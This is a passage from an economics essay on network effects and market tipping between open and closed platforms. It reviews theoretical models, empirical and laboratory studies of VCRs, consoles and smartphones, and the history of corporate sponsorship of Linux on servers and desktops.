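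A simple case of their model shows who gains from a free platform. Suppose each system consists of a platform and one application, and each would attract 100 buyers if everything were free. For every $2 added to a system's price, it loses two buyers and the other system gains one. If one company owns both the closed platform and its application, it charges $67 for the pair and sells 67 of them. The application maker on the open platform also charges $67 and sells 67, so buyers pay the same for either system, and the application maker receives the full price of the open one.

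The open system does better if separate companies own the closed platform and its application. Each company then adds its own profit margin, so the closed pair costs $91 and sells 45 units, while the open system costs $73 and sells 73 units. A company that owns both parts, as Microsoft owns Windows and Office, avoids this problem because it takes into account that a high price for one part reduces sales of the other.

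Economides and Katsamakas conclude that the closed system will probably have the larger share and the larger profit, even if switching to the open one costs users nothing. But this depends on the closed system starting with more potential buyers, which they justify on the grounds that Windows has more applications. With equal demand and no switching costs, the open system ties with a closed system that has one owner and outsells one that has two. Their model therefore explains how Windows could keep its lead better than it explains how Windows gained it.

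They also find that an industry built on an open platform supports a wider variety of applications than one built on a closed platform. Users who pay nothing for the platform are willing to pay more for applications, so application makers earn more, and this draws more of them into the market. This compares two separate industries, so it does not show that developers would leave an established closed platform for a new open one. A related chapter, *Linux vs. Windows* (Economides and Katsamakas, 2006), finds that investment in applications is also higher when the operating system is open. Whether an open operating system itself gets more investment than a closed one depends on factors such as the number of developers and how much they gain in reputation.

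### When people can use both

Everyone in the model of Linux and Windows chooses one system. *Coexistence and Market Tipping in a Diffusion Model* (Leoncini, Rentocchini and Vittucci Marzetti, 2010) lets people use both. In this model, adoption spreads like an infection, as current users of a program persuade others to try it. Some users of the rival program refuse because switching is too much trouble. Others give up a program because it works badly with the one that people around them use.

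In the simplest version, each program persuades people at a constant speed. It can survive alongside an established rival if

speed of persuasion × compatibility > odds that a user of the rival refuses it

If 60% of the rival's users would refuse the program, the odds of refusal are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If 80% would refuse, the odds are 4. A program whose left-hand side equals 2 would survive in the first case but not the second. If both programs pass this test, they coexist. If only one passes, it takes the whole market. If neither passes, the program with the better start wins.

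Persuasion can also speed up as a program spreads. A closed program may get cheaper as its owner divides the development cost among more customers, and an open one may improve as more users contribute to it. The two programs can then coexist from some starting points, but from others one takes the whole market.

Perfect compatibility removes this danger, even if persuasion speeds up. If 60% of the closed program's users would refuse the open one and 20% of the open program's users would refuse the closed one, the model's formulas predict that 91% of people will use the closed program and 45% the open one, with 36% using both. But the closed program's owner can make it less compatible, and Leoncini and colleagues find that this can tip the market in the owner's favour.

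Unlike Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model, this one does not let the company set its price with future users in mind, so compatibility and switching costs can decide the outcome even without such pricing. An open project could improve its chances by making its software read its rival's files or by copying its rival's menus, which may be easier than making a much better product.

### Buyers who look ahead and prices that can change

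In 2003, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat wrote that buyers who also consider a system's future value would not threaten Windows, because Microsoft could still win every newcomer with a low enough price. The 2006 version adds the condition that buyers must expect Windows to be worth more than Linux over the whole period of use, after discounting. If they expect Windows to be $10 a year better for one year and $10 a year worse for the next five, most would choose Linux even if Windows were free.

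Buyers who look ahead can also help Microsoft, since a large lead is worth more to them if they expect it to last. This gives the company a reason to influence their expectations. The 2006 version quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, asking who would take over a part of Linux if its lead developer left. But buyers may worry that Microsoft will raise its prices once Linux is no longer a threat.

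The assumption that Linux has a fixed price of zero leaves out what users spend to set it up. The 2003 paper reproduces a Boston Consulting Group estimate for a network of 1,000 users, in which Linux software cost $99 and Microsoft's cost $144,000. Installing and connecting either system cost $8,000 in labour, which for Linux was more than the software and hardware combined.

Assuming that Linux's price is fixed at zero also leaves out any response from its supporters. Economides and Katsamakas show that if adopting an open platform is costly enough, an application maker can gain by paying part of the cost for every user, including those who never buy its application. A company such as IBM, which sold proprietary applications for Linux, could therefore sponsor Linux.

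Microsoft also has more freedom to set prices than the model allows. In the model, it charges every newcomer in a given period the same price. But in 2002 its head of sales told managers they could use a special fund for large deals to offer governments and other big institutions steep discounts or even free software, and instructed them, "Under NO circumstances lose against Linux". Selective discounts cost less than a price cut for everyone, so an incumbent may be able to defend itself more cheaply than the model implies.

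### When quality depends on spending

In the model of Linux and Windows, a system improves because people use it, and neither side decides how much to spend on research. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat say a full treatment of fixed investment in learning is beyond their paper's scope because it is hard to solve even for two ordinary companies. Economides and Katsamakas likewise leave quality, innovation and competition over several periods to later research. Ignoring research spending may be reasonable for software that its users can repair, but much less so for an airliner, a computer chip or a large AI model, where most of the cost comes before anyone uses the product.

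Development costs can weaken the closed company. In the worked example, Microsoft would earn $50 per newcomer as a monopolist but only $38 when competing with Linux. If keeping Windows up to date cost $45 per newcomer, Microsoft could cover that as a monopolist but not as a competitor. In the 2006 version, a fixed development cost in every period also makes Microsoft more likely to be forced out eventually, although planning ahead still lets it stay longer.

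Development costs can also weaken the open rival. If quality depends on spending, the closed company's $38 per newcomer can fund a lot of research, while a product priced at zero earns nothing from its users. Even thousands of fault reports from Linux's users cannot make up for the lack of a factory or laboratory. The open product then needs money from elsewhere, such as governments or companies that sell complements. The parameter s cannot represent this funding, because it measures what a product gains from each user, not what somebody is willing to spend before the product has any users.

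Open developers also face this choice on a smaller scale. Gaudeul (2008), in *Open Source Licensing in Mixed Markets*, considers a developer who can already use her own program but would have to do extra work to make it easy for beginners. If she has no competitor, she does the work only if

strength of the network effect × share of beginners > cost of the work

Suppose an open-source developer is deciding whether to make her program easier for beginners. The network effect has a strength of 10, so her benefit is 10 times the share of potential users who are beginners, and the work takes effort equal to 3 on the same scale. She does it if half of potential users are beginners, because the benefit is 5, but not if only a fifth are, because the benefit is then 2. An open program can therefore be excellent for experts and remain too difficult for everyone else. A closed developer who needs paying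 customers has a stronger reason to do this work.

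## What data and experiments show about tipping

Economists have looked for tipping in price and sales data, laboratory games and a randomised trial with real users. They have found network effects large enough to change who leads a market. Predicting the leader has been much harder, partly because sales figures rarely show whether people chose a product for its popularity or its quality.

### Why popularity and quality look alike

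Suppose a chat program's market share rises from 20% to 80% in three years. Its users may have drawn in their friends, or its maker may have fixed faults that rivals ignored. In both cases sales grow along with the number of users, so a researcher with no record of the fixes will attribute the growth they caused to users drawing in friends.

Each market also has only one history. During a contest, researchers see only a snapshot, so they can't be sure whether the market is tipping or the rivals will coexist, as the economist Dylan Minor explains in Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012).

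A researcher can learn more about tipping by finding something that changed a product's price or popularity but not its quality, by comparing several countries, or by setting up an artificial market.

### Spreadsheets and video recorders

Brynjolfsson and Kemerer (1996), in *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software*, estimated how much each feature of a spreadsheet program added to its price between 1987 and 1992. Among programs that were otherwise alike, a 1% larger installed base, or number of users, was associated with a 0.75% higher price.

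Brynjolfsson and Kemerer found that programs using the menu layout of Lotus, the dominant standard, cost 46% more on average. In an earlier draft, they estimated this premium at about 30%, so its size depends a good deal on the estimation method.

These are some of the few results that concern revenue, not just use. But a program that was better in unmeasured ways would have had both more users and a higher price, so the 0.75% estimate may be too high. The menu premium is more encouraging for a newcomer, because a company can copy a menu layout before it has any users.

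Video recorders are the classic case of a market that tipped. Sony introduced its Betamax format in 1975, and the Japanese company JVC introduced VHS a year later. Betamax accounted for most production until 1977 but fell behind in 1978, according to *The Triumph of VHS over Beta* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1991). JVC had the support of its parent company, Matsushita, and of most other distributors in Japan, the United States and Europe. Betamax sales kept rising until 1985, seven years after the format fell behind, so rising sales did not mean it was keeping up with VHS.

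A head start was not enough for Sony. Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, estimated the network effect from American data and used it to model what would have happened if Sony had pushed its machines aggressively at the start. He concluded that Betamax would probably have dominated the market in 1985. Instead, the format disappeared in 1989. This fits the theory that a sponsor gains most by spending early, but the conclusion depends on how reliable the model is.

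### Games consoles

Sony took a lesson from Betamax when it launched its PlayStation games console in the United States in 1995, and tried to get as many games for it as possible. It charged game makers a royalty of $9 per copy, while Nintendo charged them $18 per copy for games on its rival console, the N64. By June 1997 the PlayStation had 285 games and the N64 had 17. By one estimate, Sony also sold its first consoles for about $40 less than they cost to make, hoping to recover the money through royalties.

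Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta (2010), in *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects*, set out to measure how much network effects concentrated the console market. They needed to compare the market with a hypothetical version in which games mattered less to buyers, because one console could have led through lower costs or better design alone.

In the 2008 version of the paper, Dubé and colleagues used monthly American data on sales, prices and available games from 1995 to 2002. Some console parts came from Japan, so movements in the yen changed prices for reasons unrelated to American demand, which helped the researchers separate the effect of price from the effect of games. They found no statistically significant preference for either console itself but a clear preference for having more games. The estimate assumes that each console's own quality stayed the same, so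 if the PlayStation's reputation improved for reasons other than its games, part of that improvement could be counted as a network effect.

Dubé and colleagues then simulated the market. Buyers in the simulation choose one console or wait, game makers supply more titles for a console with more owners, and both companies set prices with later sales in mind. Demand also varies at random from month to month. The researchers ran each version of the simulation 5,000 times and recorded the larger console's share of all owners after 25 months.

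With buyers' taste for games at a quarter of its estimated strength, the larger console's share averaged about 59%. At full strength, it averaged 83%. The paper uses this difference of 23 percentage points as its measure of tipping, which compares a strong network effect with a weak one rather than with none.

The likely winner also depended on how strongly buyers valued games. When Dubé and colleagues set this taste at three-quarters of its estimated strength or less, Nintendo finished ahead in every run because its console cost $122 to make and Sony's cost $147. At full strength, Sony finished ahead in 84% of runs because it attracted more games than Nintendo would have with the same number of owners. Both companies also priced below cost at first in the full-strength runs, which they did not do when the network effect was weaker.

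These results depend on how far ahead buyers look, which Dubé and colleagues assumed rather than estimated. In the main version, a benefit next month is worth 90% of the same benefit today, so a benefit a year away is worth 28%. If the monthly figure is 80%, the market no longer tips and Nintendo always wins.

The real market was also less lopsided than the simulated one. Sony outsold Nintendo by almost 50%, taking roughly 60% of their combined sales. Dubé and colleagues caution against using the simulation to explain what happened, because it leaves out falling production costs and lasting differences in buyers' tastes. The 23 points are best read as the effect games could have had on a similar market.

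Smartphone competition is closer to a repeated trial, because the same systems compete in many countries. Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin (2020), in *Heterogeneous Applications and Platform Competition*, report that Apple and Android long shared the market almost equally in the United States and a few other large, rich countries, while most countries tipped to Android. Smaller systems such as Windows Mobile disappeared from the American market. So whether a market tips can vary by country even when the competing technologies are the same. But countries also differ in income and taste, and treating them as repeats of one experiment means assuming that these differences don't matter.

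### Contests in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can choose which technology is better and repeat the contest. Hossain and Morgan (2009) did this in *The Quest for QWERTY*. According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, they put 80 people into groups of four, and each group chose between two platforms over 15 rounds. For the first third of the game, only one platform was available, usually the worse one.

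Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, illustrate this kind of game with two buyers and two sellers who each choose an island to trade on. Each wants to meet many traders of the other type and few of their own. The table shows a seller's earnings, minus the entry fee, in one version of the game.

| Who is on the seller's island | Island A | Island B |
|---|---|---|
| Both buyers and the other seller | 9 | 7 |
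| One buyer | 7 | 5 |
| Both buyers, but not the other seller | 10 | 8 |
| Nobody else | 1 | 1 |

Island A is better if everyone goes there. But everyone choosing B is also an equilibrium, because a seller who moved to A alone would see their payoff drop from 7 to 1. The group could therefore get stuck on B, just as the two departments could get stuck with the worse word processor.

Hossain and Morgan ran sixty contests, and all of them tipped to the better platform. Even when that platform arrived second and cost more to enter, it had 90% of the players after four rounds. The economist Tyler Cowen responded in *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (Marginal Revolution, 2009) that the theory of people getting stuck on a worse platform "probably should be laid to rest".

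Bozzo (2009), an economics blogger, objected that the game left out what makes Arthur's model tip. Past choices added nothing to a platform's value, and every group had two players of each type in every round, so the outcome couldn't depend on who arrived first. Nothing reinforced an early lead, so it is not surprising that it faded. Bozzo was wrong to believe that the game had a single equilibrium, but his main point is right. The experiment tests whether people can move together to a better platform, not whether chance events early on can decide a long contest.

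Heggedal and Helland tested how robust the result was, using 108 students in Norway. With the original payoffs, they got the same outcome as Hossain and Morgan, and in the final contests groups agreed on the better platform in well over 90% of rounds. They then changed one payoff, so that in the version shown in the table, a seller who had both buyers to herself on island B earned 19 instead of 8.

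This should not have mattered, but the better platform's share fell below 30% in the last ten rounds. A seller in that position would stay on B for 8 points anyway, since moving to A would give her 1. The buyers and the other seller would all gain by moving, so the situation couldn't last. "Everyone on A" was still an equilibrium and the best one for the group.

The groups mostly failed to settle on either platform, rather than getting stuck on the worse one. In the final contests, players changed platforms 27% of the time, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland found that players tended to repeat whatever had paid well before, so an occasional large payoff on the worse platform kept drawing them back. The researchers interpret the larger payoff as a chance of monopoly profit. A software firm might similarly stay with a weak platform in the hope of being its only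 supplier.

They also found that an early monopoly for the worse platform had a lasting effect, contrary to what Hossain and Morgan found. It made players about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform under the original payoffs and 11 points less likely under the changed ones, although the first figure is less certain.

*Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) varied the differences between two competing platforms. When one was better for everybody, markets tipped to it, even where the theory also allowed both to survive. Markets tended to tip even when the platforms were identical. The two coexisted only when each suited a different type of player, and the advantage of using the better-suited platform had to be considerably larger than any general difference in quality. This matches the illustrative model of tipping, in which technologies coexist if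 differences in taste (t) outweigh the network effect (g).

In the 2011 experiments, the better platform did less well in games where it was the riskier choice for a player unsure what the others would do. Its share in those games stayed at around 50% to 60%, as Heggedal and Helland point out. An open technology with no established supplier may look risky in the same way.

### A trial with real users

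Expectations matter in most of these models, but researchers can rarely change them in a real market. *Promoting Platform Takeoff and Self-Fulfilling Expectations* (Boudreau, 2021) describes an experiment that did so during the launch of a website where students and graduates of an American university could form teams and design internet-connected products. Over 60 working days, 16,349 people received invitations. Some invitations, chosen at random, stated how many users and companies the organisers expected to join that year.

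About 5% of the people invited joined. Including a forecast of the number of users reduced this by about one percentage point on average. Among invitations that mentioned 100 companies, Boudreau estimated that 2.2% of people joined if the forecast was 2,500 users, 3.8% if it was 10,000, 4.3% if it was 25,000, and 5.1% if there was no forecast.

Participation was about two points higher when the forecast was 10 companies instead of 100. Boudreau suggests that more companies would have split users among more contests and made it harder to find teammates. So growth on one side of a platform can make the platform less attractive to the other side.

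Boudreau presents the trial as evidence that a platform can help itself take off with simple statements about its future. The results support a narrower conclusion, that a pessimistic forecast can discourage people. Even the most optimistic forecast did not attract significantly more users than no forecast. The forecasts had no detectable effect after the platform passed 1,000 users. This fits the theory that expectations matter most at the start, although the later estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect.

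### From small groups to companies

The players in Hossain and Morgan's experiment knew exactly what they would earn on each platform in every situation. They could switch in any round, and only four people had to agree. A company choosing an operating system has to guess how good it will be and bear the cost of switching, and it may have to keep the system for years. These differences make it harder for a better technology to win in a market than in the laboratory.

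In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016) ran an experiment to test Farrell and Saloner's model of bandwagons, in which players cannot reverse their choices and know only their own preferences. People readily followed others who had switched, but they were more reluctant to go first than the model predicts. If companies behave the same way, an open technology may need someone to adopt it first even when most potential users would follow.

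Companies can also coordinate by forming a consortium, signing contracts or waiting for a large customer to commit, whereas Heggedal and Helland did not let their players talk to each other. A converter can also let companies try a new technology without abandoning the old one. The laboratory failures therefore show that people can fail to agree on the better option even without switching costs or any doubt about which option is better, but not that companies would fail too.

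The market studies don't measure how much the lack of a sponsor disadvantages an open technology, because every spreadsheet, recorder and console in them had a company behind it that could cut prices or pay for complements. They also provide little evidence about who controls the leading edge, since they track sales and prices within one generation of products.

### Forecasting the winner

Most of the market evidence indicates that a larger installed base, or the complements it attracts, makes a product more valuable to later buyers. The size of this effect varies too much to apply an estimate from one market to another. A price premium for spreadsheets can't be converted into an expected share for an AI testing tool, and even the console estimate depends on an assumption about buyers' patience.

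Forecasting which technology will win is even harder. Arthur's model implies that one technology will take over but not which one, as IPdigIT's *An introduction to the economics of platform competition* (2020) notes. In the console simulations, when Dubé and colleagues gave the two consoles identical costs and appeal, the larger one ended up with 83% of owners on average. From the start, buyers expected one particular console to win, but it won in only about 55% of runs.

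The more realistic version gives Sony an 84% chance of winning, which is much closer to what happened, but it relies on figures estimated from seven years of sales. An analyst in 1995 would have had to guess how much buyers cared about games. If that guess had been a quarter too low, the model would have predicted a certain win for Nintendo.

Researchers have a better chance of predicting whether a market will tip at all. In *When Do Markets Tip?* (2013), Hossain and Morgan assumed that users think only a few steps ahead, rather than being perfectly rational, and obtained a single prediction in every case. Their model predicts that a single platform will dominate if each person uses only one platform and one is better for everybody.

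Heggedal and Helland used similar reasoning to explain their players' first moves. This reasoning correctly implied that most players would start on the better island in the version shown in the table, even with the payoff of 19. But it did not explain why they later left, which depended on what each player had happened to earn by then.

Forecasts for real markets also have to specify where they apply. In February 2012, Kellogg Insight wrote that coexistence among smartphone systems seemed assured for the near future. Apple and Android did share the American market, but by 2020 most countries had tipped to Android.

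## Linux: rival companies sharing the cost of an operating system

From the late 1990s, competitors including IBM, Intel and Hewlett-Packard (HP) put money and programmers into Linux, even though the theory of sponsorship suggests that it should struggle to find funding because nobody owns it. These companies sold complements to the operating system, such as servers, chips and support contracts.

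Linux itself is only the kernel, the core program that controls a computer's devices and divides its memory and processor time among other programs. Companies such as Red Hat combine it with an installer, other software and technical support in a package called a distribution.

### Why rivals paid for the same product

Suppose three server makers each need an operating system. General work, such as managing files and memory, costs $60 million a year, and adapting the system to one company's own machines costs another $10 million. A company that maintains its own system spends $70 million a year. If the three split the general work equally, each spends $20 million on that and $10 million on adapting the system to its own machines, or $30 million. Customers who no longer pay for an operating system also have more to spend on servers.

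The companies could instead buy a system from one of the three, but its owner could then raise the price or favour its own machines. Computer makers had faced this problem with Unix, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T. In 1988, several large makers formed a rival group because they feared AT&T's control and rising licence fees (West and Dedrick, 2001, *Open Source Standardization*). West and Dedrick argue that Linux appealed to IBM, HP and Compaq because it could replace their weaker versions of Unix without making them depend on a competitor. PC makers also wanted a server system that didn't depend on Microsoft.

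Each company in the example would still be tempted to let the other two pay for the general work. But it would have to spend the $10 million on adapting the system to its own machines, because nobody else will do that. This reasoning is supported by Henkel's model, in which companies gain from sharing when their improvements complement one another, and lose less of their competitive advantage when they need different things and don't compete too fiercely.

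### The licence as a rule for sharing

Linux's copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a modified version of the kernel to release its source code under the same terms. HP can therefore improve the kernel without fearing that IBM will sell a better, private version of HP's work. Bruce Perens, then HP's senior strategist for Linux, made this point to Vaughan-Nichols in *IBM and Linux*. He said that HP and IBM had not traditionally worked well together, and that only the GPL ensured that partners could.

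Unix shows what can happen without such a rule. AT&T and the University of California, Berkeley, developed separate versions, and software written for one would not run directly on the other. Berkeley later released free versions under a licence that let users keep their changes private. Apple used the code in Mac OS X but kept its own interface closed, and Microsoft put some of the networking code into Windows.

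But copyleft doesn't force every company to share its changes, and open software can succeed without it. A cloud company can run a modified kernel on its own servers without publishing the changes, because it isn't distributing them. It still has a practical reason to publish, since a new kernel comes out about every ten weeks and the company would have to refit its private changes each time. Apache, a free program that sends web pages to visitors' browsers, has a looser licence and still ran an estimated 60% of web servers in 2000.

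### IBM's billion dollars

Wladawsky-Berger (2006), an IBM executive, recalls first hearing serious talk of Linux from people in supercomputing. IBM organised its Linux effort around the end of 1999. It sold several lines of servers with different operating systems, and Linux could run on all of them. IBM also wanted to catch up with Sun Microsystems, whose Unix servers were popular with internet companies.

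In December 2000, IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, promised to spend $1 billion on Linux the following year and said that about 1,500 IBM developers were already working on it (Wilcox 2000, *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001*). The head of IBM's Linux Technology Center told Computerworld that the sum combined every division's Linux budget, including salaries, training, research and marketing (*Will IBM Linux budget partially eclipse Sun*). But two analysts told Vaughan-Nichols that it also covered work on AIX, IBM's own Unix. IBM refused to give a breakdown.

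Probably only a small part of IBM's money went to improving the code that everyone shared. According to Webster (2002), in *Consulting Times*, the Linux Technology Center had about 250 people and a mission to improve Linux for all users, not just for IBM's products. If each person cost $200,000 a year, the center would have cost $50 million a year, or a twentieth of the pledge. IBM also helped found the Open Source Development Laboratory, where programmers could test Linux on large machines, but the lab's 19 backers contributed only a little over $20 million in total. IBM probably spent much more on its own products and marketing.

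The head of IBM's server business claimed that the company had recouped most of its billion-dollar investment in Linux within a year through sales of software and systems. He credited Linux for 13% growth in mainframe sales in 2001, the first increase in more than a dozen years, according to Datamation's *Quiet LinuxWorld belies rapid acceptance of Linux*. IBM reported $1.5 billion in Linux revenue for 2002 and said the business was profitable, according to InternetNews' *LinuxWorld Speakers See Money in Linux*.

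These figures don't show what IBM earned from its investment. Recouping $1 billion in sales doesn't mean recouping it in profit, and some customers might have bought other IBM products if Linux hadn't been available. One analyst noted that a few mainframe sales could account for much of the return.

A Sun executive also attacked IBM's claim that a mainframe could economically replace as few as 20 Linux servers, saying that the mainframe started at about $400,000 while 20 small servers cost at most $40,000. Sun had an obvious interest in making this comparison, which ignores the cost of running 20 machines. IBM stood to gain more sales like the one to Telia, a Scandinavian telephone company that replaced 70 Sun servers with a single IBM mainframe.

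IBM kept its database and other business software proprietary and adapted it to run on Linux. Proprietary software still brought in 20% of IBM's revenue at the time of Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz's 2009 study, *Pragmatism, not ideology*. IBM gave up the chance to charge for the operating system so that it could sell more of the layers above and below it.

IBM's support also changed expectations. The analyst Dan Kusnetzky told Vaughan-Nichols that large companies usually choose a database and applications before an operating system. Small Linux suppliers were often not invited to compete, but IBM could reach the executives who made these decisions. IBM's billion dollars can't explain Linux's early growth, though, because Linux already accounted for a quarter of server shipments in 1999.

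### What Linux displaced

The table shows the market research firm IDC's estimates of each system's share of new server shipments. West and Dedrick report the figures up to 2000, and InformationWeek's *Windows And Linux Gain Ground* gives those for 2002. NetWare was a proprietary system made by Novell.

| | 1995 | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 18% | 38% | 41% | 55.1% |
| Linux | 0% | 16% | 27% | 23.1% |
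| Unix | 25% | 19% | 14% | 11% |
| NetWare | 35% | 23% | 17% | 9.9% |
| Other | 22% | 4% | 1% | about 1% |

Linux's apparent decline after 2000 may come from changes in how IDC made its estimates. IDC's own comparison shows Linux's share rising slightly, from 22.4% in 2001 to 23.1% in 2002. Windows' share rose much more that year, from 50.5% to 55.1%, so Windows gained most from the decline of Unix and NetWare.

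Unix and NetWare lost market share for years before their sales fell. Yearly server shipments grew from 2.2 million in 1995 to 6.1 million in 2000. Based on IDC's percentages, Unix shipments rose from about 550,000 to 850,000 over that period, and NetWare shipments from 770,000 to just over a million. Linux and Windows took most of the growth. By 2002, Unix shipments had fallen to about 630,000 and NetWare shipments to 560,000.

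This fits West and Dedrick's account of who adopted Linux. Companies rarely move an established application to a new system, because the benefits seldom justify the cost. Internet providers, students and website developers had new work to do and little invested in older systems. Internet uses made up 40% of customers' spending on Linux servers in 1999. Many large companies already ran several server systems, so they could add Linux for a new website without replacing anything.

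Linux has since become the main system in parts of the server market where Windows once seemed likely to win. It runs most of the websites whose operating system W3Techs can identify. Microsoft (2025) reports that 66% of customers' processor cores in Azure, its cloud computing service, run Linux.

Microsoft's behaviour supports the explanation based on complements. In 2001, when it competed with Linux mainly by selling Windows, its chief executive called Linux "a cancer". In 2009, it contributed more than 20,000 lines of code to the kernel, initially to help Linux run on Hyper-V, its software for running several operating systems on one machine. Microsoft now earns money when a customer rents an Azure server to run Linux.

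### Why moving from Unix was cheap

Linus Torvalds, then a Finnish student, designed Linux to behave like Unix. An engineering association had begun work in the 1980s on POSIX, a published standard for the requests that programs make to a Unix-like system, such as opening a file. Programmers can move a program that follows POSIX to another compliant system by recompiling it, which translates its source code for the new machine. By the end of 1992, Linux complied with POSIX, so companies could reuse much of the software they had written for Unix.

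They could also keep their staff. Administrators who knew Unix learned Linux fairly easily, according to an eWeek account of IBM's mainframes. West and Dedrick estimate that Linux inherited more than 20 years of investment in Unix software, training and consulting. In the illustrative tipping model, Linux therefore started with an installed base above zero, because its users could draw on much of what Unix users had built.

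Moving from Unix to Linux also saved money on hardware. Many Unix systems ran on their makers' own expensive machines, whereas most Linux users chose cheap servers with Intel chips, which benefited from the PC industry's economies of scale. Windows users who moved to Linux did not save in this way, because Windows ran on the same cheap machines. Low switching costs and cheap hardware may explain why Linux threatened Sun before it threatened Microsoft.

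### Counting free copies

IDC's 2002 figures cover only commercial distributions of Linux, so a company that downloads Linux for 50 servers adds nothing to the count. Shipments also leave out older machines that people have converted to Linux. In September 1999, users had built almost 40% of installed Linux servers themselves. Linux's share of use was therefore probably higher than 23.1%, but the licence data can't show by how much.

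Greenstein and Nagle (2014) studied one example of such uncounted software, the Apache web server, in *Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache*. From a 1% sample of public-facing web servers in the United States, they estimated that economic statistics could be missing between $2 billion and $12 billion because Apache has no price. This is 1.3% to 8.7% of the country's recorded investment in packaged software.

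In *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation*, Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2021) followed web server software at more than 200,000 medium and large American organisations from 2001 to 2018 and estimated the mismeasurement at over $4.5 billion. Neither study can be used to correct IDC's figures, because Apache also runs on operating systems other than Linux. But both show that software with no recorded sales can be worth billions to its users.

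### Who writes the kernel now

Linux began as a volunteer project, as popular accounts say. Torvalds announced it in 1991 and built the first versions over the internet with a loose group of dozens of programmers. Unpaid developers made only 11.8% of contributions by 2014 and 7.7% by 2016, according to the Linux Foundation (2016). The foundation attributed the decline to employers soon hiring experienced kernel developers.

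Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 changes in the kernel released that February. They came from 2,141 developers, and Corbet identified 227 employers. Developers without an employer made 3.9% of the changes. Another 9.8% came from people whose employer Corbet could not identify, so volunteers made at most about 14%.

The table compares ten employers. Maintainers are the developers who review other people's changes and sign off on those they accept.

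| Employer | Main business | Share of changes | Share of maintainers' sign-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Chips | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Google | Advertising and cloud computing | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Red Hat | Linux distributions and support | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| AMD | Chips | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Qualcomm | Chips | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| NVIDIA | Chips | 2.8% | 2.4% |
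| Meta | Advertising | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| IBM | Services, software and mainframes | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Arm | Chip designs | 1.4% | 8.9% |

Most of these companies sell a complement to Linux. Meta instead gains mainly as a user, because it runs Linux on its own servers. It also employs maintainers who approve many changes written elsewhere, so its influence is larger than its own contributions suggest. No company has more than 12% on either measure. Even Red Hat and its owner, IBM, together made only 7.4% of the changes.

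The figures don't measure how difficult or important each change was, and employees don't always follow their employer's priorities when they review code. But the figures are evidence against one of West and Dedrick's worries from 2001, that companies would invest too little in a product they could not own. The 2026 release had the most developers on record.

### Why the desktop was different

Linux had about 1% of the desktop market in 2000, while Windows had 92%. Office workers needed many applications and had to exchange files with colleagues who used Windows. A web server, by contrast, needed only a few programs, and open-source versions of these already existed. It could also exchange data with any visitor's computer through the internet's published standards.

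Many early server users could install Linux themselves, but most people use whatever system comes with their PC. PC makers saw little alternative to Windows on desktops and depended on Microsoft for nearly all their desktop sales. Promoting Linux meant risking retaliation from Microsoft to win a few customers.

No large company had as much to gain from desktop Linux as IBM had from server Linux. The most valuable complement to the operating system on office desktops was Microsoft Office, and Microsoft also owned Windows. Sun and Corel adapted their office software to Linux, but they had far fewer users than Microsoft, which made it harder to attract new ones.

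Desktop Linux did find customers where these obstacles were small. Burlington Coat Factory, an American retailer, bought 1,250 Linux PCs to run its 264 stores, and the Japanese chain Lawson agreed to put 15,000 Linux computers in its shops. A shop computer runs only a few programs, and the company can install the same system on every machine. These cases suggest that the main obstacle was what office and home users needed beyond the operating system itself, rather than Linux's ability to run on a PC.

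Valve, a video game company, has since become a sponsor of Linux with a complement to sell. It owns the online game shop Steam and sells the Steam Deck, a handheld game console that runs Linux. Notebookcheck's *2025 could finally be the year of the Linux desktop* (2025) reports that Linux reached 5.03% of American desktops. It gives Valve's efforts and the end of Microsoft's support for Windows 10 as likely reasons, so we can't tell from the figure how much Valve contributed.

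Linux's latest worldwide share of PCs is 6.12%, according to StatCounter data reported in *Linux vuelve a superar el 6% de cuota en PC según StatCounter* (Pomeyrol, 2026). The measured share has been erratic, rising from 3.81% in May 2026 to 8.76% in August, then falling to 4.54% in September.

People are unlikely to have changed operating systems that quickly. One explanation is that AI programs browsing the web look like Linux users, as Harper (2026) discusses in *Linux Desktop Market Share Surge Past 10% May Be AI Bot Driven*. Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Surpasses Double-Digit Market Share* (2026) raises another possibility, that StatCounter moved traffic from its "unknown" category to Linux. Even at the August peak, Linux would have less than a tenth of desktops.

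Applications, file formats, pre-installation and sponsorship all favoured Windows on the desktop, so Linux's failure there can't show which mattered most. Android phones also use the Linux kernel, but they had a powerful sponsor in Google.

### Use, revenue and the leading edge

Linux displaced Unix and NetWare on servers by share of use, and it later overtook Windows on websites and in Azure. Its share of revenue grew much more slowly. Datamation reported that IDC expected Linux machines to account for 8.4% of spending on the servers themselves in 2004, compared with 39.6% for Unix and 32.2% for Windows. In 2002, Unix had sold fewer than half as many licences as Linux, but it ran on much more expensive machines.

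Linux did not reduce Microsoft's revenue at first either. Windows revenue rose by 12.4% in 2002, while total spending on operating systems rose by 4.3%, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC*. The Windows figure includes desktop sales and purchases customers made ahead of a change in Microsoft's licensing terms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of competition on servers.

Companies that specialised in Linux fared worse than those selling complements. Shares in Red Hat, VA Linux and Caldera soared after the companies went public, but by the end of 2000 they had lost 93% to 97% of their peak value. Linux adoption kept growing anyway. Much of the money Linux generated went to companies that sold or rented the machines it ran on, and some now goes to Microsoft.

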